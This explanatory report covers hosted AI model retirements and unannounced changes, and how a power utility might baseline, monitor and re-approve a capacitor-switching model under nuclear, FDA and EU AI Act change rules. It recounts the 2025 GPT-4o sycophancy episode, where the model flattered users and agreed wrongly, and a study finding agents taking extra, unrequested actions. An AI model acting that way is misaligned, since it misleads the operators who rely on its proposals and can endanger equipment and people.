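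The replacement may differ between the two clouds as well. In the government cloud, Microsoft upgraded the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5.1, where it had a matching offering. GPT-4.1 was due to retire less than seven months later, on October 14, 2026. The gap was even shorter in the commercial schedule, which in June listed GPT-4.1 mini as the replacement for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini was due to retire on October 1, and GPT-4.1 mini 13 days later.

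TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), which compiled its dates from the vendors' pages, reports that from December 1, 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Existing software keeps running, but its answers, speed and cost change. For a shop's chatbot, this is probably better than an outage. But a utility whose software still requested Gemini 2.5 Pro would get switching proposals from a model it had never tested, and its logs might record the old name.

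### Lost parameters and fine-tuned models

Moving to a new version can also mean losing a control that the old one offered. The temperature parameter adjusts how strongly the serving software favours the most probable next fragment of text. If p is a fragment's original probability and T is the temperature, the new probability is

p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all fragments)

Suppose the model's next fragment decides whether it proposes to connect a capacitor bank, with a 70% probability of connecting it and a 30% probability of leaving it off. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.2, the probability of connecting it rises to 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6%. Two related parameters, top_k and top_p, exclude unlikely fragments. A low temperature makes repeated answers more alike, and therefore easier to test, but it does not make them correct.

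Anthropic has removed all three parameters from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, which returns an error if a request includes one. Earlier API versions return the error only if a request to Claude 4.7 or a later model sets a parameter to a non-default value. A utility that had approved Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of 0.2 could not keep that setting when it moved to Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead, but asking a model to be consistent does not change the probabilities in a known way.

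OpenAI's replacements for the GPT-5 family bring similar changes. GPT-5 has a "minimal" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. TecAdmin reports that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna lack this setting, and that GPT-6.2 Sol also rejects "none", so its lowest level is "low". GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. The utility would therefore have to rewrite the software that handles the model's switching proposals.

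The utility may also have had the vendor fine-tune the model. In fine-tuning, the vendor trains the base model further on examples the utility supplies, such as several years of switching decisions, and serves the result only to that utility. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as their base model. The utility still has its switching records, but it needs another base model to train and must test the result from the start.

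A utility that fine-tuned a model through OpenAI may not be able to train a replacement there. OpenAI has been closing self-service fine-tuning to more and more customers since May 2026, and from January 6, 2027 no existing customer will be able to start a new training job. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until October 14, 2027, so two utilities that trained the same base model on similar records could face deadlines nine months apart.

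OpenAI is also withdrawing tools that a customer might use to manage the change. It plans to shut down its Evals platform, which customers can use to test models, on November 30, 2026. It also plans to stop hosting customers' prompts that day, so customers have to move them into their own software. A utility leaving GPT-5 would lose the vendor's testing tool 11 days before the model's scheduled shutdown.

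### Changes without a new version name

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model kept its name but became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal appears to have weakened another that had kept the flattery in check.

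OpenAI's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release checked for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. Users' reactions made the problem clear over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days.

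A change like this would matter in a control room. Suppose an operator asks, "I can connect the second bank now, can't I?" while a major line is out of service. The right answer is no, because the voltage would exceed its upper limit, but a sycophantic model is more likely to agree. A test that used a neutrally worded question about the voltage might find no difference between the two versions. The dated API versions of GPT-4o protected customers from such updates. OpenAI also sold an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, that was meant to follow the model in ChatGPT, and customers who used it had accepted such changes in advance.

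A dated name gives no protection if the fault is in the serving software. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published that September, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse:

| Fault | Start | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | August 5 | Fix deployed from September 4 |
| A misconfiguration made the servers pick very unlikely fragments, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 | September 2 |
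| A compiler error made the software sometimes miss the most probable fragment | August 25 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model |

The first fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A utility that asked for a switching proposal every five minutes would have sent 12 requests in that hour, and on average about two would have gone to the wrong servers. A customer whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some customers would have had repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

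Anthropic found the faults mainly because users complained. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had encountered the problem. The three faults produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. The first fault took about a month to correct.

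These faults are the AI counterpart of the firmware release that reads current 20% too low. Microsoft assures customers that the weights of its generally available models are fixed and that security patches to the serving software do not affect outputs. That may well be true of patches that work as intended, but Anthropic's output changes were unintended.

There is less public evidence for 2026, and most of it comes from customers. On OpenAI's forum, one customer reported in November that a model had changed although the configuration had not. Another thread describes voice agents performing worse in languages other than English, and compares the alias gpt-realtime-mini with its dated version from October 2025. Neither complaint proves that OpenAI changed anything, since a customer's own inputs can also change. Customers with the voice agent problem could at first go back to the dated version,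 but OpenAI shut it down on July 23, 2026.

### Why vendors retire models

Anthropic attributes its retirements to a shortage of computing capacity, saying it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI gave a similar reason in November 2026 when it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT. It generally retires models two generations back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes OpenAI as saying that this "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models".

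Old models take up capacity even when few people use them, because a server has to hold a model's weights in memory to answer requests. If one copy of a model needs eight processors and the vendor keeps two copies in each of ten regions, the model ties up 160 processors, even if requests keep them busy only 5% of the time. The vendor cannot use the idle time to serve a newer model unless it unloads the old one. *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (The Hans India, 2026) reports that only about 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

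Safety is the other reason for retiring models. OpenAI says in the introduction to its list of retirements that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones. Since 2025, however, it has given more mundane reasons for particular API retirements, such as declining usage, better reliability and a simpler choice of models. Capacity and convenience therefore seem to explain most retirements, although a vendor that discovered a dangerous flaw might have good reason not to describe it.

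A utility can keep a model for longer by hosting it, or may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI to keep using a model after its shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate, ends researchers' comparisons and creates safety risks. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again, but has given no date.

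## Recording a model's baseline and sorting its changes

A utility can tell that its model has changed only if it has a record of what it approved. For a relay, that record is mostly a settings file and a firmware version. The capacitor-switching model needs a longer record because its proposals depend on the prompt, the tools and the vendor's servers as well as the weights.

### The baseline record

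The table shows a possible baseline for the capacitor example. Retrieval data are documents that the utility's software looks up and adds to a request.

| Item | What the utility writes down | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated name, release date, earliest retirement date | Only the vendor knows which weights it runs |
| Request settings | API version, reasoning effort, temperature if available | Utility |
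| Prompt | Full text and its hash | Utility |
| Tools | Code version of each: read voltages, read outage list, run power flow, propose switching | Utility |
| Permissions | Names of the banks, and whether an operator approves each operation | Utility |
| Utility's safeguards | Reject any proposal that a calculation puts above 144.9 kV | Utility |
| Vendor's safeguards | Filters the vendor has described, with the date of the description | Vendor only |
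| Retrieval data | Switching manual (with revision number), crew notes from the last 30 days | Utility |
| Serving route | Seller, region, deployment type, automatic upgrades refused | Utility for the account settings, vendor only for the servers and their software |
| Grid conditions studied | Short-circuit strength at each substation, with all lines in service and with a major line out | Utility |
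| Test results | Every question, answer and score, with the date and the engineer's name | Utility |

The utility can check its own baseline entries automatically by having its software hash the prompt and the tool code before each request and stop if the hash differs from the approved one. Crew notes change daily, so the baseline can only fix where they come from and how the software selects them. A log should keep the exact text of every request so that an engineer investigating a bad proposal can see which notes the request contained.

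The utility has to take the vendor's entries on trust. A response usually includes a version name, but the vendor's software writes it. During the serving faults that Anthropic described in 2025, customers could not have detected the problem from the version name. The utility should mark these entries as the vendor's statements so that nobody later assumes an engineer checked them.

The cybersecurity baselines in CIP-010-4 list software, ports and patches, but not grid conditions. The capacitor model's baseline needs a row for them because the model, like the relay at Sir Adam Beck, can become unsafe when the grid changes. Recording the reason for each choice also helps, and the water district in California now does this for its relay settings.

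### A daily test for unannounced changes

Because the utility can't inspect the weights or the serving software, it has to monitor the model's answers. It can send the model the same 100 questions every day. Each question describes an invented set of voltages, bank positions and line outages, and engineers have already worked out the right proposal for it.

The utility first runs the questions for a few weeks to learn how much the score normally varies. Suppose the approved version gives the right answer 96% of the time, and every question is equally likely to go wrong. If the utility sets an alarm for ten or more wrong answers in a day, chance alone will trigger it two or three times a year. If a version that is right only 90% of the time then replaces the approved one, the alarm has a 55% chance of going off on the first day and a 91% chance within three days.

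The total score can hide a change. A new version might get 96 answers right, as the old one did, but fail on four different questions, so the utility should compare the answers one by one. If the model answers four questions correctly every day for a month and then gets all four wrong on the same morning, something has probably changed.

Borderline questions are more sensitive to changes in a model than easy ones. Suppose that in one borderline case the approved version proposes connecting a bank in half of its answers. If the utility asks 20 times a day, it will get between 5 and 15 "connect" answers on about 99% of days. If a changed version proposes connecting the bank 80% of the time, the utility will get 16 or more on 63% of days. The 20 requests reveal the change at least as well as the 100 ordinary questions do, but they do not show which version is better.

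The utility should send the test questions through the same account, region and request format as its live requests. It should also spread them over the day, because a test run at a single time might miss a fault that appears only when the vendor's servers are busy. Even a test spread over the day would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's routing fault. That fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so on average fewer than one of the 100 daily questions would have reached a wrong server.

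When the alarm goes off, the utility can rerun the fixed questions. If the result is the same, the safest response is to have an operator approve every switching operation while the vendor explains what happened. Fixed questions are useful for this check because, unlike live inputs, they don't change with the weather or the load.

### A rule for sorting changes

When the utility learns of a change, it has to decide how much work the change requires. It should restudy the model if the change replaces the weights, lets the software take a new kind of action, or moves the grid outside the conditions in the baseline. It can do a retest, running its standard test cases again, if the change could alter the answers but the utility can inspect all of it. A change that can affect neither the answers nor the permissions, such as a bigger disk for the logs, needs only an entry in the record. An engineer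 who is unsure should choose the stricter treatment.

| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt with the same limits | Retest | An engineer can read both texts but can't predict every answer |
| New tool that only reads data | Retest | The model's inputs change, its permissions do not |
| New tool that operates other equipment | Restudy | The software gains an action that nobody has studied |
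| Moved alias | Restudy | Different weights, possibly already in use |
| New version from the same vendor | Restudy | Different weights |
| New vendor | Restudy, plus a review of the contract and security | Every vendor-controlled entry is new |
| Same version through another cloud company | Retest | Same weights, different serving software |
| Weaker network, same model | Restudy | The earlier analysis no longer describes the grid |

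A reworded prompt can be hard to sort because an engineer has to compare the meaning of the old and new texts. Suppose the old prompt reads "never propose an operation that would take a substation above 144.9 kV", and someone shortens it to "keep substations below 144.9 kV where possible". The number is the same, but the new wording turns a limit into a preference, so the change calls for a restudy.

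Adding a tool can also be a small or a large change. A weather forecast gives the model another input, so the utility can test whether the model handles a missing or outdated forecast. A tool that adjusts transformer taps, which also raise or lower the voltage, is a much larger change because the model could connect a bank and move a tap at the same time, pushing the voltage further than either operation would alone.

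When an alias moves to a new model version, the utility should study that version as it would any other. The utility may not learn of the move until the new version has been making proposals for days, so it should treat the move as an unauthorised change and review those proposals.

The effect of a network change has to be calculated, because the daily test's questions describe the old network and the daily test will not detect it. The 30 Mvar bank from the earlier example adds about 2.8 kV at a strength of 1,500 MVA, so the prompt might allow the model to connect it only when the voltage is below 142 kV. If a nearby power plant then closes and the strength with all lines in service falls to 1,000 MVA, the bank adds 3%, or 4.1 kV. Connecting it at 141.9 kV would then raise the voltage to 146 kV, which is above the limit.

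The utility could use the 15% trigger from PRC-027-1, since short-circuit strength rises and falls with fault current. But a drop in fault current of just under 15% would increase the bank's effect to about 3.2 kV without triggering a restudy. To allow for such a drop, the utility would have to lower the threshold in the prompt from 142 to about 141.6 kV.

Changes can also come from another program or from the organisation. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A routine update to the first can make the second less accurate, even if the second is unchanged. An update to the utility's load forecaster could do the same to the capacitor model, so the utility should retest the capacitor model after each one. Schnurr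 also counts changes to human oversight. If the utility halves its night shift, operators have less time to check each proposal, even though the software is the same.

The utility should compare each retest with the last full study, just as NERC keeps the 10,000 A baseline in place until an engineer restudies the settings. Suppose the utility accepts any change that lowers the model's test score by no more than two percentage points. If it compared each retest only with the previous one, five rewordings that each lowered the score by one point would all pass, and the score would end up five points lower.

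### The "more than minimal" tests for US nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry has sorted changes this way for decades. Every plant has a final safety analysis report that describes the plant and analyses the accidents it must withstand. The rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the plant's operator change what the report describes without asking the regulator first, provided that the change doesn't require new technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. The left column below paraphrases the criteria from *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations. The right column gives possible equivalents for the capacitor model.

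| A licence amendment is necessary if the change would | Equivalent for the capacitor model |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed | Overvoltages happen more often |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction of equipment important to safety | Wrong proposals become more common |
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident | Overvoltages are higher or last longer |
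| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction | A wrong proposal affects more substations |
| Create the possibility of a different type of accident | Voltage collapses where engineers had studied only overvoltage |
| Create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result | The model switches one bank in and out repeatedly |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | Someone raises the 144.9 kV limit |
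| Depart from the report's method of evaluation | Someone replaces the test questions with easier ones |

The last criterion is especially useful for AI. A nuclear operator needs approval to change an element of its method unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. If a utility could change its model and its test together, a better score might only mean that the test had become easier.

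When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1999) issued the rule, it discussed the "minimal increase principle." For the consequences of an accident, its staff limited a minimal increase to 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory guideline, unless a stricter guideline in the commission's review plan applied. For example, if the report calculates a radiation dose of 15 rem and the guideline is 25 rem, the gap is 10 rem, so an increase of up to 1 rem is minimal. An advisory committee to the commission objected that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, even though staff and industry agreed on it.

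The committee was also concerned about incremental changes, with good reason. Under the rule, the safety analysis report includes the results of earlier evaluations, so the operator evaluates each new change against the plant as the last change left it. If the operator uses the full 10% of the remaining gap each time, the gap shrinks from 10 rem to 9, then 8.1, then 7.3. After ten changes the dose is 21.5 rem and almost two-thirds of the original margin is gone, even though no single change was more than minimal.

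The nuclear operator must write an evaluation explaining why each change needs no licence amendment, and send the commission a summary at least every 24 months. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and of changes to procedures for five years. A utility could do the same for every model change it decides not to restudy, so that someone outside the team can later check whether the team sorted the changes honestly.

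The criteria are harder to apply to a new model version. A nuclear engineer who replaces a pump knows how the new pump can fail, but nobody can list all the ways a new set of weights might fail, so the utility usually could not rule out a malfunction with a different result. It also could not easily measure a minimal increase in frequency. If the old version makes one wrong proposal in 1,000, the utility would need well over a million test cases for each version to reliably detect a 10% rise. If the utility applied the nuclear criteria faithfully, almost every new version would need fresh approval.

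On June 11, 2026, the commission began letting nuclear operators use an industry method instead of the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. The method is apparently meant for plants that have a full calculation of accident probabilities. A utility has no comparable calculation for a general-purpose model.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

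The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a different approach to medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each one, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August.

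Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For example, the manufacturer of a hypothetical program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require at least 2,000 new images, a separate test set that is never used in training, and a detection rate of at least 95% on every type of scanner. The impact assessment might include the risk that the retrained program could do worse on the oldest scanners, and explain how the manufacturer would notice.

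If a retrained program detects only 93% of bleeds on one scanner, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours as well, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA, however good the test results are. The plan limits both the type of change and its measured effect. Relay engineers do something similar when they prepare a second settings group for a line outage, but they know the exact values the relay will use, whereas the device manufacturer doesn't yet know the program's new weights.

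A utility could write such a plan for the changes it makes itself. The plan might allow weekly updates to the retrieval data, new capacitor banks of up to 30 Mvar at substations the utility has already studied, and prompt changes that leave the voltage limits alone. Each type of change would have its own tests and pass marks, which the engineers would agree on before any particular change became urgent.

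### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines the two approaches. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider (the company responsible for it under the Act) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the same company continues to use the system.

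Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service do not count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them at the start and included them in the technical documentation. A program that adjusts itself within documented limits could qualify. A hosted model with fixed weights does not learn in service, since the vendor replaces it with another version. The utility would instead have to argue under Article 3(23) that it had planned for the replacement.

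Whether that argument would succeed is unclear. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, significantly changing the tool's accuracy. He concludes that the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the update, and notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to write that assessment. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, but this observation does not favor the industry. Practitioners in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* also find the definition vague.

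The European Commission's *Recital 128* suggests strict treatment. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance and make a system count as new. A new set of weights seems at least as important. However, Schnurr cites EU guidance on product rules under which a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. In the capacitor example, the utility's second assessment could keep the tests of the switching permissions and repeat those that depend on the model's answers.

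These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk those AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, defines a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

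A model that switches a capacitor bank might or might not be high-risk. If independent relays would disconnect the bank before an overvoltage caused damage, the utility could describe the model as an optimisation tool. Without those relays, a wrong decision could damage equipment and perhaps injure someone. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as a narrow gateway to high-risk status, with several conditions, all of which a system must meet.

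The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't clearly separate high-risk systems from others. Systems that forecast electricity demand or warn the control room of an impending outage are not high-risk. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects them for a human operator to check is not. The difference may be how critical the decision is, but a utility would have trouble applying that test. Most of the excluded examples only forecast or advise, so giving the capacitor model authority to act would probably make the high-risk label more likely.

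The amended EU AI Act applies the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027. AI in products covered by separate EU safety legislation, such as lifts and medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The changes took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The new dates do not depend on when the remaining standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies can't count on another delay.

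A system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For a device like a relay, this exemption could last for decades. But a European utility that starts using a hosted model in November 2027 would have to replace it by about early 2029, given the lifetimes vendors now offer, and the replacement could well be a significant change that ends the exemption.

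### When the vendor controls the change

These rules all assume that the applicant knows what will change. A nuclear operator designs its own modification, and a device manufacturer chooses the data for retraining, but a utility that buys a hosted model knows little more than the name of the next version. A change plan that read "the vendor will replace the model with a better one" would not describe a modification.

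The EU rules could still leave the utility responsible. Schnurr explains that a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose AI system becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the model. A utility that turned such a system into a safety component for the grid would be in the same position. It would have to show how the system behaves even though it hadn't trained the underlying model.

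A contract could give the utility some of the missing control by requiring the vendor to keep a dated version running for a fixed period, give notice before changing the serving software or filters, and offer the successor early enough for a full study. In the EU, the amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs. A breach is punishable. But when another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system should not be changed in that way, which a vendor could do with a sentence in its terms of use. A small utility in the United States would have no legal right to such help, and probably too little bargaining power to insist on much.

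Vendors could also disclose when they change the serving software, which would help a utility explain an alarm from its daily test. Disclosure is less useful for new weights, because a vendor's own tests can miss a change in behavior, as OpenAI's did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The vendor could run the utility's questions before release, but a later version might then be trained on them.

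The utility could also approve the test instead of the change. It would fix its questions and pass marks in advance and accept any version that passed. This needs nothing from the vendor, but it drops the part of the FDA's approach that limits what kind of change can go ahead. A test written for the old version covers the mistakes that engineers expected from it, and a new version may make different mistakes.

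Treating every new version as a major change is the most reliable option for a utility that wants the model to switch banks by itself, but it limits how long the utility can use each version. If a study takes four months and a version is on sale for 427 days, the average for the three versions compared earlier, the utility gets at most ten months of use from each. The next version must also arrive early enough to be studied before the current one is retired. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale exactly four months before the retirement date of Opus 4.5, so a four-month study would leave no time to correct any problems it found.

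A utility that hosts the model's weights itself comes closer to what the nuclear and medical rules assume. It can fine-tune the model on its own switching records, write a plan for doing so each year, and keep the old weights if the new ones fail the test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning on capacitor records would be unlikely to do that. The utility would still have to study the original weights once, without knowing much about how their developer trained them.

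## Testing a new model version against the old one

To restudy a model, a utility has to compare the new version with the old one on the same cases. The new version can score higher on average and still be worse at cases operators no longer check closely, so a higher average isn't enough reason to adopt it.

Take a test of 1,000 switching scenarios for which engineers have already worked out the right proposals. The old version gets 920 right. The new one gets 950, so it looks like a clear improvement:

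| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 895 | 25 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test shows whether such a gain could be luck. It ignores the scenarios in which both versions are right or both are wrong, and compares the 55 that the new version fixed with the 25 that it broke:

(55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 11.25

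If the versions were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 by chance in only 5% of tests, and would reach 11.25 in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The new version is therefore almost certainly better on average. But 25 of its 50 failures are negative flips, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Operators who have watched the old version succeed in those cases for months have learned to trust it there.

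Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the number of flips by all the cases, which gives 2.5% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases the old version got right, which gives 2.7%. The gap widens when the old version is less accurate. If it had been right only 300 times, the same 25 flips would be 2.5% by the first method and 8.3% by the second.

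### Early studies of incompatible updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied people who make decisions after reviewing an AI system's output. These people have to learn when the system fails. An update that makes the system more accurate can still make the team perform worse, because the person's experience no longer matches the system's behaviour. In three high-stakes fields, they found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed retraining with an extra penalty for errors the old version did not make.

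A control room operator may have learned that the old version is reliable on quiet mornings and weak during maintenance outages. If the new version has the opposite pattern, the operator will closely check its good proposals during outages and approve its bad ones on quiet mornings with little review.

Negative flips can appear even without a deliberate change to the model. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the flips were equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other would turn about 5.2% of the images from right to wrong without improving overall accuracy.

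Yan and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which they call focal distillation. Training penalizes the new network for departing from the old one's output, with a larger penalty on inputs the old one got right. In one experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed close to 30%.

Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, compared Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 after fine-tuning both on the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong. About 10.4% must have gone from wrong to right, so about a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong. Training a small add-on to keep the new model close to the old one reduced the number of answers that went from right to wrong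 by about 40% and also raised accuracy.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that consistency has value even when both versions are wrong, because users learn to cope with familiar mistakes. If the old version always connects one bank too early, the operators know to wait. If the new version makes a different mistake at the same substation, that knowledge no longer helps them, but the change would not count as a negative flip.

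Hosted models can change substantially within months. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%, about what a coin toss would score on a yes-or-no question (recounted in Cacioli, *Beyond the Mean*, 2026).

The training remedies require access to the model's weights, so only a vendor, or a utility that hosts its own model, can use them. A vendor would also choose which old answers to preserve, and it is unlikely to prioritize answers about capacitor switching.

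### Regressions in current models

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 public test questions 50 times each, for a total of 135,000 answers. They changed only the model's name in the request, much as a utility would if it switched models but kept its prompt and software.

A question counted as reliably better or worse only if its share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as the likely cause. Xu and Wu checked this method by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times and found no false changes.

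| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

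The first upgrade raised every average but made the model reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. A utility would probably see smaller shares on easy, routine cases, because the researchers chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. But those harder cases are also where an operator most needs to know what the model will do.

The 3.9-point loss in the last row of the table shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a looser scoring method that does not penalize small formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good at the tasks as GPT-5.5 but worse at keeping to the exact format. A person reading its answer might not mind, but software that reads a bank's name from a fixed field could reject the proposal.

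Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes a test that is closer to a test of switching equipment, because it graded the models' actions. Toloka, a company that evaluates AI models, gave the models 711 office workflows, such as updating a customer's case, and ran each one five times. A run passed only if it left the database in exactly the right state. At matched reasoning settings, two variants of GPT-5.6 scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower than GPT-5.5.

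In the workflows that went from reliably succeeding to reliably failing, two-thirds of the failures happened because the model took extra actions or wrote wrong values. Almost none happened because it couldn't find the right information. The rate of exact duplicate tool calls rose from 19% to between 24% and 30%, depending on the configuration. In the capacitor example, a second request to connect a bank that is already connected may do nothing, but if the model connects the right bank and then another at the next substation, the voltage could exceed its limit.

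OpenAI says the same upgrade improves agent performance with minimal changes to the surrounding software. Both accounts may be accurate, since Toloka itself found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent evaluations. Toloka sells evaluations and benefits from results like these, but it reports the main weakness of its comparison. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so an unannounced change to OpenAI's servers could explain part of the difference.

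Whether a model upgrade helps can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with human grades. Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement on the 2019 queries from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A good report from another utility would therefore be weak evidence unless that utility used a similar prompt.

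### Run-to-run variation

A negative flip can also occur by chance, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. If both versions are right half the time in each of 40 borderline scenarios, running each version once per scenario will produce about ten spurious negative flips and about ten spurious improvements.

Xu and Wu measured how inaccurate single-run comparisons are. They drew one answer per question from each model and found 175 apparent negative flips, of which only 87 were reliable regressions in the full data. The full data contained 202 such regressions, so the single draws missed more than half of them. Cacioli similarly found that, with two small Llama models, one run per question missed 42% of the reliable changes and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

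A stable average does not solve this. Yu and colleagues repeated their tests of Gemini models three times and saw the average agreement vary by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the example with 40 borderline scenarios, the total score would typically change by only about three out of 1,000 from run to run, even though each of those 40 results is as random as a coin toss.

The utility should therefore repeat every scenario, including those that appear unchanged. Running 1,000 scenarios 50 times each on two versions takes 100,000 requests. Xu and Wu collected more than that in about two weeks, so the work is feasible.

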